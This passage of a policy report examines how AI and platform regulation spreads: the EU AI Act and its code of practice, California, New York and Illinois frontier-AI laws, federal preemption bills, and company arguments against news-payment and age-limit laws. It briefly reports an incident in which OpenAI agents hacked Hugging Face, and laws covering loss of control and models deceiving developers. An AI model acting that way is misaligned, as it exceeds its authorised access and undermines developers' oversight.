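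| South Korea | Dropped | Softened. Risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" uses | Softened. Safety duties only above 10²⁶ calculations | ₩30 million (about US$20,000) | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| Vietnam | Partly borrowed, including harmful manipulation | Borrowed, including checks before use | Dropped as a separate category | Left to government decree | In force since March 2026, with 12 to 18 months' grace for existing systems |
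| Kazakhstan | Borrowed, including social scoring and manipulation | Softened. Three levels of risk with lighter duties | Dropped | Small fixed fines | In force since January 2026 |
| Brazil (bill) | Borrowed | Borrowed, with impact assessments | Borrowed, with payment for copyrighted training material added | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per violation | Passed the Senate in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted by the end of 2025 |
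| Japan | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | None | Fully in force since September 2025 |

Kazakhstan's list of bans is the best evidence of copying, because it repeats several of the EU's, including those on subliminal techniques and on exploiting people's age or disability. South Korea's law is harder to attribute. Its legislators had been considering AI bills since 2020, before the Commission proposed the EU's Act, and its threshold for the most capable models, 10²⁶ operations of training compute, is ten times the EU's. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, so this part of the Korean law probably came from the United States.

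Countries that followed the EU borrowed its categories much more readily than its penalties. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million, or 3% of its global revenue if that is more. South Korea's maximum fine is roughly 1/800 of that €15 million, and no large company would redesign a product to avoid it. Brazil's bill is the closest to the Act overall, but its cap on fines comes from Brazil's own data protection law.

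Most of these governments also wanted to attract AI companies. The South Korean and Vietnamese laws combine regulation with support for the industry, such as funding and data centres. Japan went further and made promoting AI the main purpose of its law. Its government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but it relies on their cooperation and on existing law. Japan had adapted its privacy law to secure easier access to European data, but it had no such reason to copy the AI Act.

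Canada and Australia planned similar laws and then dropped them. Canada's 2022 bill would have regulated "high-impact" systems, but it lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Australia proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in September 2024, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025) reports that the government paused the plan in mid-2025 as its priorities moved to productivity and growth. Australia did not follow the EU on AI, although it was willing to be the first country to restrict children's social media accounts.

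The United States has chosen voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on a four-point plan that includes internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In Britain that December, developers voluntarily signed ten principles that a foundation had drafted after a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Both agreements cover some of the same subjects as the EU's rules, but neither lets a regulator fine a company that breaks its promise.

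### The code of practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant only for the most capable models. In September 2026 the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

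The list included no major Chinese developer, and TechInformed had found none among the first signatories the Commission published. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how they do so.

Companies that signed the EU code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. These companies also would not want to lose the European market. OpenAI counts EU countries among its top markets for subscribers in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*.

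#### One safety framework for the world

The code's safety chapter requires developers to write a framework describing how they assess and reduce severe risks. The large American developers do not appear to keep a separate framework for Europe. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared developers' policies with the code and listed one framework each for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI (2026) has since published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, explaining how its practices fit both the EU code and California's law on frontier developers.

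OpenAI's new document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The EU code requires signatories to assess the same four. California's law does not list manipulation, and in April 2025 OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracked, so the manipulation category very probably came from Europe. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the code.

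The frameworks began outside the EU. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, before the EU had agreed on the Act, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own. The EU code turned much of this practice into an official standard. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows influence in both directions, since it draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on METR's comparison of the companies' own policies.

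California also deserves some of the credit. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the state's law, and now uses the same document for "other regulatory requirements". When two large jurisdictions ask for similar documents within months of each other, a company saves work by writing one that satisfies both. That makes it impossible to say how much of the result either jurisdiction would have achieved alone.

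A safety framework is hard to confine to one market because a developer usually trains a model once and releases it in many countries. Testing whether the model could help someone make a weapon costs the same whether or not Europeans will use it, and the results apply everywhere. The Act's bans are much easier to confine. OpenAI tells its customers to avoid prohibited practices "where the EU AI Act applies", so an employer elsewhere only has to follow local law and OpenAI's general rules.

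#### Enforcement begins

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including one in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how the companies had changed their safety and security practices in response. If its questions lead to further changes, users outside Europe will probably benefit too, because the companies train and test their models for all markets together.

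The Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A group of organisations and researchers has written to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check these declarations. Until it can, the spread of safety frameworks is better evidence that companies publish similar documents than that they take similar precautions.

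### AI products that came late to Europe

Companies have often responded to European rules by releasing products later in Europe. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about two months later than in most of the world, because Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information. Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 after the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' posts, and launched a more limited version in March 2025. Apple introduced its AI features on American iPhones in October 2024 but on European ones only the following April, blaming the Digital Markets Act for the delay.

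These companies were responding to privacy and competition rules, not the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. But their decisions show that companies can switch off many AI features, such as assistants, in the EU's 27 countries, fix the legal problem and switch them on again without changing them for Americans.

The delays also show that Europe's market is large enough to bring companies back. Meta returned after nine months, with fewer features, while its block on news in Canada has lasted more than three years. Meta has been more restrictive with some models that developers can download and modify. Several of these, released in 2024 and 2025, process images as well as text, and their licences gave no rights to companies based in the EU. European developers had fewer models to build on, and the rest of the world got versions that Meta had not adapted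 to European rules.

### Does retreat spread too?

The order of events mostly suggests that other governments weren't copying the EU's delays, because they had begun to retreat before it did. By the time the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, Canada's bill had lapsed, Japan had passed its lighter law, Australia had paused its plan and South Korea's government had said that it would hold off on fines.

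These governments hesitated partly because they feared falling behind in AI and knew that the Trump administration opposed strict rules. The Act itself may also have put some of them off. IAPP lists mounting criticism of the Act's complexity and compliance burden among the likely reasons Australia changed course, along with the British and American examples. If so, the Act made Australia less likely to adopt a similar law, which is also a form of diffusion.

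Kazakhstan, South Korea and Vietnam went ahead with their laws after the Commission proposed its delay. Vietnam's parliament passed its law three weeks later, on 10 December 2025, and all three laws took effect between January and March 2026. South Korea's duties for high-impact AI therefore took effect almost two years before the EU's equivalent rules are due to start. South Korea had less reason to postpone them, because its law was already milder and companies faced no immediate fines.

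Brazil could be a better test, because its bill is closer to the EU's original. If the lower house weakens the high-risk rules and cites Europe's delay as a reason, that would be good evidence that Europe's retreat is spreading. Without that citation, the change could instead be the result of pressure from Brazilian companies or the US government, which have their own reasons to oppose the bill.

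### Failing or only slow?

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a research group in Washington, argued in 2022 that the Act would have a global impact but only a limited Brussels Effect. Events since then have supported his view. No larger economy has copied the Act, two countries that planned something similar gave up, and the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems that were supposed to be a model for others.

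More countries may copy the AI Act in time, since it is only two years old and data protection law took 25 years to get from Hesse to the EU. But there is little reason to expect AI laws to spread as widely as privacy laws have. When the GDPR took effect, many countries already had privacy laws to revise and wanted to keep receiving data from Europe. Few countries had AI laws in 2024, and the EU offers no similar incentive to pass one.

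A count of national laws also leaves out the Act's main influence on the United States, which is on what companies do. Most of the leading American developers have signed at least the safety chapter of the code, and some now assess risks that American law does not require them to. The EU has thus influenced companies in a larger economy, but this influence is easy to reverse, because a developer that no longer feared European enforcement could drop those assessments without breaking any American federal law.

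## AI laws of American states: Colorado, California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois now require AI developers by law to take some of the measures in the EU's code of practice. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have copied most of its text. Colorado passed an earlier law, in May 2024, on how businesses use AI to make decisions about people. No larger state has adopted that law, and Colorado repealed it before it took effect.

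### Colorado's law and the states that passed it over

Colorado, which has about six million people, passed a law in 2024 covering "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and healthcare. The law required developers of these systems and the businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

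Colorado's high-risk category and its division of duties between developers and users resemble those in the EU AI Act, but Colorado left out the EU's banned uses, checks before sale and rules for general-purpose models. Its legislators had worked with colleagues in Connecticut, whose senate passed a similar bill a few weeks earlier, so some of the European influence probably came through Connecticut.

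Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act despite misgivings he expressed publicly, and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before that date, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

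The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers much the same decisions but requires notices and a right of appeal instead of risk programmes and yearly assessments. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the procedure. A business must tell people before it uses automated decision-making technology to help decide about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the technology's role. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a business generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

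Even this version may be enforced lightly at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) notes that the attorney general intends to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants a binding delay of at least 12 months instead. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original law in April 2026 and that enforcement was still suspended in October.

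Virginia, with nearly nine million people, came closest to following Colorado. Its legislature passed a narrower version in early 2025, covering an AI system only if the system was a principal basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill that March, arguing that it would drive away jobs and investment and that existing laws prohibited discrimination. In Texas, a legislator proposed a similar bill in December 2024 but replaced it within months. The law Texas passed in June 2025 mainly bans building or using AI for particular harmful purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material.

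California regulates automated decisions through its privacy law. Its rules start on the same day as Colorado's, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, finds that the two states set "vastly different thresholds" for who is covered.

Colorado's law most likely failed to spread because so many businesses would have had to comply. Banks, hospitals, landlords and employers all make the kinds of decisions the law covered, and they have influence in every state legislature. Colorado also had no results to show other states. Its governor had doubts about the law, and the state kept postponing the start date. This may have deterred some states, although Youngkin's stated reasons did not depend on Colorado's experience.

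### From a vetoed bill to a shared text

A law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, affects far fewer businesses. Most of them are in California, where the first attempt to regulate them failed. The legislature passed that bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and, from 2026, to hire independent auditors every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

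Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report put more weight on transparency. SB 53, which he signed that September, mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version used SB 1047's thresholds, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

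The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaces the earlier text with one that repeats California's definitions almost word for word. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Both also exclude falls in share value from property damage. The two legislatures are very unlikely to have chosen the same figures and exclusion independently.

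Illinois followed in early July 2026 with SB 315, which Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". The table draws mainly on two law-firm comparisons, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

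| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Same |
| Large developers | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
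| Report on each new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
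| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The later laws are stricter than California's in several respects. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and created an office, funded by developers, to administer the law. Illinois added audits, reviving an idea that Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

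Under Illinois law, an auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the developer chooses the auditor. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay for a legal research institute, Bullock (2026) expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, and points out that Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write rules to prevent this.

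Copying also spread a weakness in California's definitions. In all three states, a developer's loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. There was no sign that OpenAI agents had injured anyone when they hacked Hugging Face, so a similar incident would be reportable only if it met another part of the definition, such as the part covering models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk.

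New York and Illinois both have smaller economies than California, so the larger jurisdiction to watch is the United States as a whole.

### Why one state's rule on models can reach the others

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard. The few large developers generally release the same model in every state, so a safety framework is as hard to confine to California as to Europe. People in other states can also read what a developer publishes to comply with California's law. A developer would gain little by moving its headquarters, because New York's law covers any frontier model that is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state.

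Companies' behavior fits this account. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a document that covers California's law and other rules. Meta kept some of its models from European companies, but there is no sign that any developer has kept a model out of California. However, New York's legislators acknowledged in their law that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the documents alone don't show that state law changed much.

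Developers with less interest in disclosure, such as xAI, are a better test of SB 53's effect. According to Bullock, xAI complies by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its precautions in general terms, and California has no realistic way to make it provide more. The law set a minimum for the whole country, but xAI could meet it with little disclosure.

State law can do more once a company has made a specific promise, because breaking that promise is a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. Under SB 53, such a dispute is now about whether the company broke the law as well as about its reputation. One drawback is that the law gives developers a reason to promise less.

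The fines are too small to matter much. The laws treat a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and even a developer at that threshold takes in $1 million every 18 hours.

Colorado's rules are much easier to confine to one state. A national employer can give job applicants in Denver the required notices, explanations and human reviews without doing the same for applicants in Dallas. Developers of decision-making software must also give their business customers information about the software, including its known limitations and the kinds of data used to train it. This requirement may have effects outside Colorado, because a developer would probably write the information once for all its customers.

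### Washington tries to override the states

Federal law can override state law. Congress can set a minimum that states are free to exceed, or it can forbid them to add anything. In 2025 House Republicans tried to block state rules without creating any federal ones. They put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into a budget bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes.

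Supporters shortened the proposed ban on state AI laws to five years, but the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1 (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In the title of a hearing that September, a House subcommittee framed the choice as a national strategy "or Californication" (House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026)).

President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republicans tried to add a block on state AI laws to the annual defence bill but dropped it in early December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

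Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. It criticised Colorado's law by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Illinois passed its law the following summer. Colorado retreated, but it had first postponed its law four months before the order, so federal pressure was at most one cause.

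Later proposals would have replaced the state laws with federal rules.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override | What would replace them | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ban in the budget bill | Most laws specific to AI, for ten years and later five | Nothing | Removed by the Senate |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | Rules close to California's, plus independent assessments | Remained a draft |
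| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Rules for developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, audits and incident reports, with no end date | A stricter version of the state rules | In committee |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | State AI laws | A duty of care, and a power to block unsafe models | No sign of a vote |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 ban, wrote the June and July proposals with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The June draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" how companies develop AI models. Trahan's office described this override as limited in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) and said that state laws on how people use AI would remain in force.

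Bullock doubted that courts would read the June draft so narrowly. He cited a 2012 Supreme Court case about a Californian ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court struck down the sales ban because it effectively regulated how they operated. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state rule on chatbots if a company could obey it only by retraining a model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override the Texas law and Colorado's new one as well.

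The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would override only state rules for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the act's targets and lists the kinds of law it would leave in place, including those protecting minors. But the act drops the three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill would be "permanently tying the hands of states".

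*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September draft, which came from the Senate, would also override state laws. Congress did not act on any of these proposals before the November elections. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reports that, as of late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned electricity costs.

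### A weaker federal rule or a copy of the states' rules

The states' laws provoked attempts to replace them with weaker rules. The ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 would have left most AI developers with no equivalent rules, and Trump's order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. However, both parties in the Senate rejected the ban, and the main House proposals since then have drawn on the state laws they would override.

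Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency rules "almost verbatim" from SB 53. The draft also used California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents instead of the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the thresholds of 10²⁶, 50 people and $1 billion, as well as the exclusion of share prices. Its audit clause also repeats Illinois's requirement that auditors have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. This is strong evidence of borrowing from smaller jurisdictions, although so far only in a proposal.

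State laws do not account for the timing of Congress's interest. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and Trahan has said this persuaded her to work on a bill. In June, because no law existed for the purpose, the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that forced Anthropic to withdraw a related model, Fable 5, from public use. These events could have led to federal legislation without any state laws, but the states supplied much of the wording and gave Republicans who wanted a single national rule a reason to offer Democrats real safety requirements in return.

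The FRONTIER Act would be stricter than the state laws in several ways. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. Its audits would cover developers that spend heavily on AI but earn too little to count as large under state law. Developers would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. Its $1 million penalty would apply for each day, so a developer that failed to publish a framework for 100 days could owe $100 million. A state court that treated the same failure as one first violation could impose only $1 million.

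A federal law would do greater harm by blocking later state laws. If Congress had turned SB 53 into a national rule in January 2026 and forbidden states to add to it, Illinois could not have required audits six months later, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have had no Illinois clause to copy. Bullock opposed the June draft mainly for this reason, even though he thought its safety rules were the best anyone had proposed in Congress. Federal laws have been much harder to pass than state laws, so a federal rule written in 2026 could remain unchanged while the models become more dangerous.

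Illinois has tried to protect the audit requirement it added. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's law lets developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. Congress could still override the law without requiring such audits.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect, unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will control both chambers that month and may want stronger rules than the Act contains. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own plan for "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

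## How companies argue against the first law and against its copies

Companies that ask Congress to override state AI laws are trying to undo copying that has already happened. Companies also try to stop a first law before anyone can copy it. In January 2021, Google's Mel Silva told Australian senators that paying for links to news would set an "untenable precedent" for Google's business and the digital economy (*Mel Silva's opening statement to the Senate Economics Committee Inquiry*, 2021).

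### Laws as precedents

Facebook (2020) called the draft news code a "dangerous precedent", though it was referring to how Australia itself would regulate technology. Industry groups have since been more explicit about copies abroad. The think tank ITIF warned in *Australia’s Digital Remuneration Mandate* (May 2025) that Australia had shown that "even a mid-sized economy can extract rents" from American platforms. CCIA's *Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act Undermines U.S. Digital Competitiveness* (2025) has a section on foreign age limits headed "Regulatory Contagion". In June, Meta (2026) addressed its objections to Australia's news levy partly to "any government considering a similar approach".

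These groups have a financial interest in the outcome. CCIA's members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, and ITIF's supporters have included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), another critic of these laws, takes money from companies on both sides of its debates, according to the disclosure in Colangelo's *News publishers, digital platforms, and bargaining codes*. These groups can also exaggerate how far a rule has spread. ITIF wrote that EU proposals were following Australia's blueprint, but the EU document it cited dates from January 2019, two years before Australia passed its code.

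A company that expects other jurisdictions to copy a law has reason to spend more fighting it than the law itself would cost. Suppose a rule costs a platform A$50 million a year in Australia, and that adopting it there raises the chance of the same rule in markets ten times as large by ten percentage points. The expected cost abroad is then another A$50 million a year.

### The main arguments and their evidence

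Meta told the Australian Senate in November 2024 that the age-limit bill was "inconsistent and ineffective", according to The News International. CCIA argues that teenagers can share accounts, fake their identity or use VPNs, so platforms bear a heavy burden for little gain in safety. Early results partly support this argument. Swan and Gossling (2026), in *Australia banned under-16s from social media*, a report for the *Sydney Morning Herald*, cite the regulator's figure of a 37% drop in under-16s holding accounts over three months and its survey of 10- to 15-year-olds, which found a drop of about a fifth. Even after the larger drop, most of the children who had accounts would still have them. They also describe a 14-year-old who got back onto Snapchat within seconds by having his mother scan her face.

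But the companies partly control how well the law works, because a platform with weak checks causes some of the failure that its trade association cites. The regulator was investigating five platforms over practices such as letting children who had said they were under 16 repeat an age check until they passed.

CCIA also argues that the age limit makes children less safe. Parents' time limits and content filters work through a child's account, so a child who watches without an account loses them. YouTube gave similar warnings before the limit took effect. Anika Wells, the communications minister, called it "outright weird" that the company kept reminding people how unsafe its logged-out service was (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Australia wants to end the era of kids on social media*). Her reply does not fully answer the objection, because parents could not set limits for a particular child even if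 YouTube made that service safer.

Age checks can also expose private data, and losing an account can isolate teenagers in rural areas or LGBTQ teenagers who have little support nearby. The Australian law requires platforms to destroy age-check data after use, which reduces the privacy risk if platforms and their contractors comply. There is little systematic evidence yet on isolation.

In the dispute over news, companies argue that publishers already benefit from the platforms. Facebook told the Australian competition regulator that it had sent publishers 2.3 billion free visits between January and May 2020. Facebook valued these visits at A$196 million, using the price of a click on publishers' own advertisements. Publishers are unlikely to have bought that many visits at that price, so the figure is probably too high.

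Colangelo goes further and suggests that publishers might sometimes owe the platforms money. The paper cites five studies that found no evidence of platforms free-riding on publishers. Two examined Google News's closure in Spain, and another examined a seven-week dispute in which Google News carried no Associated Press articles. These studies are good evidence that removing links can hurt publishers, but they don't establish how platforms and publishers should divide the gains from links, which is what a bargaining law is meant to settle. A publisher can benefit from Google's traffic and still get a poor deal because it has no alternative.

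Meta says the Australian levy is effectively a digital services tax because it falls on revenue instead of profit and, in the draft, applied to only three foreign companies. It also argues that the levy breaks Australia's trade agreement with the United States, in which Australia promised to treat American companies no worse than local ones. A government can set size thresholds that spare local firms without mentioning nationality. But one of the three companies was TikTok, which has a Chinese parent, and American companies such as OpenAI benefit from the exclusion of AI search services, to which Meta objected.

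CCIA makes a similar complaint about the age limit, which restricts ten platforms, eight of them owned by American companies. The other two are TikTok and Kick, a streaming service run from Australia. American companies bear most of the burden because they own most of the largest platforms. This is weaker evidence of discrimination than an exemption for an Australian rival of the same size would be.

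Companies also object to a patchwork of rules. In 2026 the International Center for Law & Economics warned that the rapid spread of age limits could fragment regulation around the world. Complying with different ages, definitions and checks costs money, especially for small companies. But this objection is to differences between laws, and copying can reduce those differences. When New York and Illinois reused California's definitions, AI developers had fewer new rules to learn than if each state had written its own. The objection can even help a rule spread to a larger jurisdiction. The European Commission cited diverging national rules as a reason for both its data protection directive and the KIDS Act.

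Companies also commonly argue that regulation drives away investment. Facebook warned in 2020 that Australia was discouraging investment while other countries were "fiercely competing" for it. This claim is hard to test because nobody can observe investments that companies decided not to make. Companies' own figures are a poor guide. The New Daily's *Five lessons for the world from Australia’s battle with tech giants*, an opinion article, accuses Google of publishing research during the dispute that grossly exaggerated Google's contribution to the Australian economy.

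#### Who should check ages?

Meta has long argued that app stores should check ages. Mi3, an Australian marketing news site, reported that the company asked for this when South Australia published its bill in 2024. With this approach, a parent could confirm a child's age once instead of separately for every app, fewer companies would handle the evidence, and the check could cover apps that a social media law exempts. But it would work poorly on shared devices and miss websites that children open in a browser. It would also move the duty from Meta to Google and Apple, which oppose the idea, according to heise online's *Digital age of majority*.

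Meta also wants parents to approve teenagers' accounts. Its head of safety, Antigone Davis, says in Mumbrella's *‘Both a burden and a privacy risk for parents and teens’* that research shows parents want a say in what is appropriate for their children. But in the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024 [Provisions]* (2024), officials say parents told them that they "do not want to bear the burden" of such decisions and would prefer a law that applied to everyone.

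Some European families who have sued platforms agree. In a letter published by SOMI (2026), a Dutch foundation that brings claims against technology companies, they told von der Leyen that putting the burden back on parents was "abandonment". A law that requires parental approval gives more protection to children whose parents have the time and knowledge to supervise them.

### Threats to leave

A company loses revenue when it leaves a market, but it can argue against a law at little cost. Past withdrawals are therefore better evidence than these arguments of how much a company will give up to avoid a rule.

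| Company and place | What it threatened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Spain, 2014 | To close Google News | Closed it until 2022 |
| Google, Australia, 2021 | To withdraw its search engine | Stayed and signed deals with publishers |
| Facebook, Australia, 2020–21 | To remove news | Removed it for about a week |
| Meta, EU, 2022 | To withdraw Facebook and Instagram if it could not send data to the United States | Stayed |
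| OpenAI, EU, 2023 | To stop operating if it could not comply with the AI Act | Dropped the threat within days |
| Meta, Canada, 2023 | To remove news | Removed it, and the block continues |
| Google, Canada, 2023 | To remove links to news | Stayed after the government limited its payments |
| Pornhub, American states, from 2023 | To block visitors instead of checking documents | Had left 23 states by February 2026 |

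The large platforms carried out threats to remove a feature, but not threats to withdraw a main product from a country or the EU. Google's threat to close its Australian search engine was hard to believe because the company would have given up all its search revenue there to avoid paying for news. Microsoft was also offering its own search engine as a replacement. Prime Minister Scott Morrison answered, "We don't respond to threats", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Stand-off as Google warns Australia over media law* (2021).

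Google also weakened its own threat. Fortune (2021) reported that the company reached a deal to pay French publishers the day before Silva spoke. Nine days after her speech, Google's *Answering your top questions about the News Media Bargaining Code* (2021) said the company was "not against being regulated by a Code". Google wanted to pay for a separate news product, not for links in search results.

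Facebook's threat was easier to believe because the company could remove news and keep the rest of its business. In 2020 it told the regulator that news was worth "virtually zero" to the company. Its evidence was weak because it relied on a 2018 change that showed users fewer news posts but didn't remove them all. Canada provided a better test because Meta removed news there, and the company says the number of people using Facebook in the country then rose. Another government that demands payment for news therefore has more reason to take the same threat seriously.

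Pornhub withdrew its main product from whole states. Its owner says complying in Louisiana reduced its traffic there by about 80%, so it would not have lost much more by leaving.

No large platform left Australia over the age limit. Complying meant losing mainly their users under 16. Swan and Gossling cite an academic estimate that Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit together earn at least A$3.2 billion a year in the country.

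### From opposing a rule to offering a milder one

Companies' arguments change as a rule moves from its first jurisdiction to others.

| Stage | Payment for news | Age limits |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first law | Google and Facebook call Australia's code unworkable and threaten to withdraw services | Meta and Google ask Australia to delay its bill |
| First year | Both sign deals to stay outside the code's mandatory rules | Platforms comply, while CCIA publishes the law's faults and asks for its suspension |
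| When other governments consider a copy | Meta removes news in Canada and later warns other governments about Australia's levy | Meta supports a common European age with parental approval and checks in app stores |

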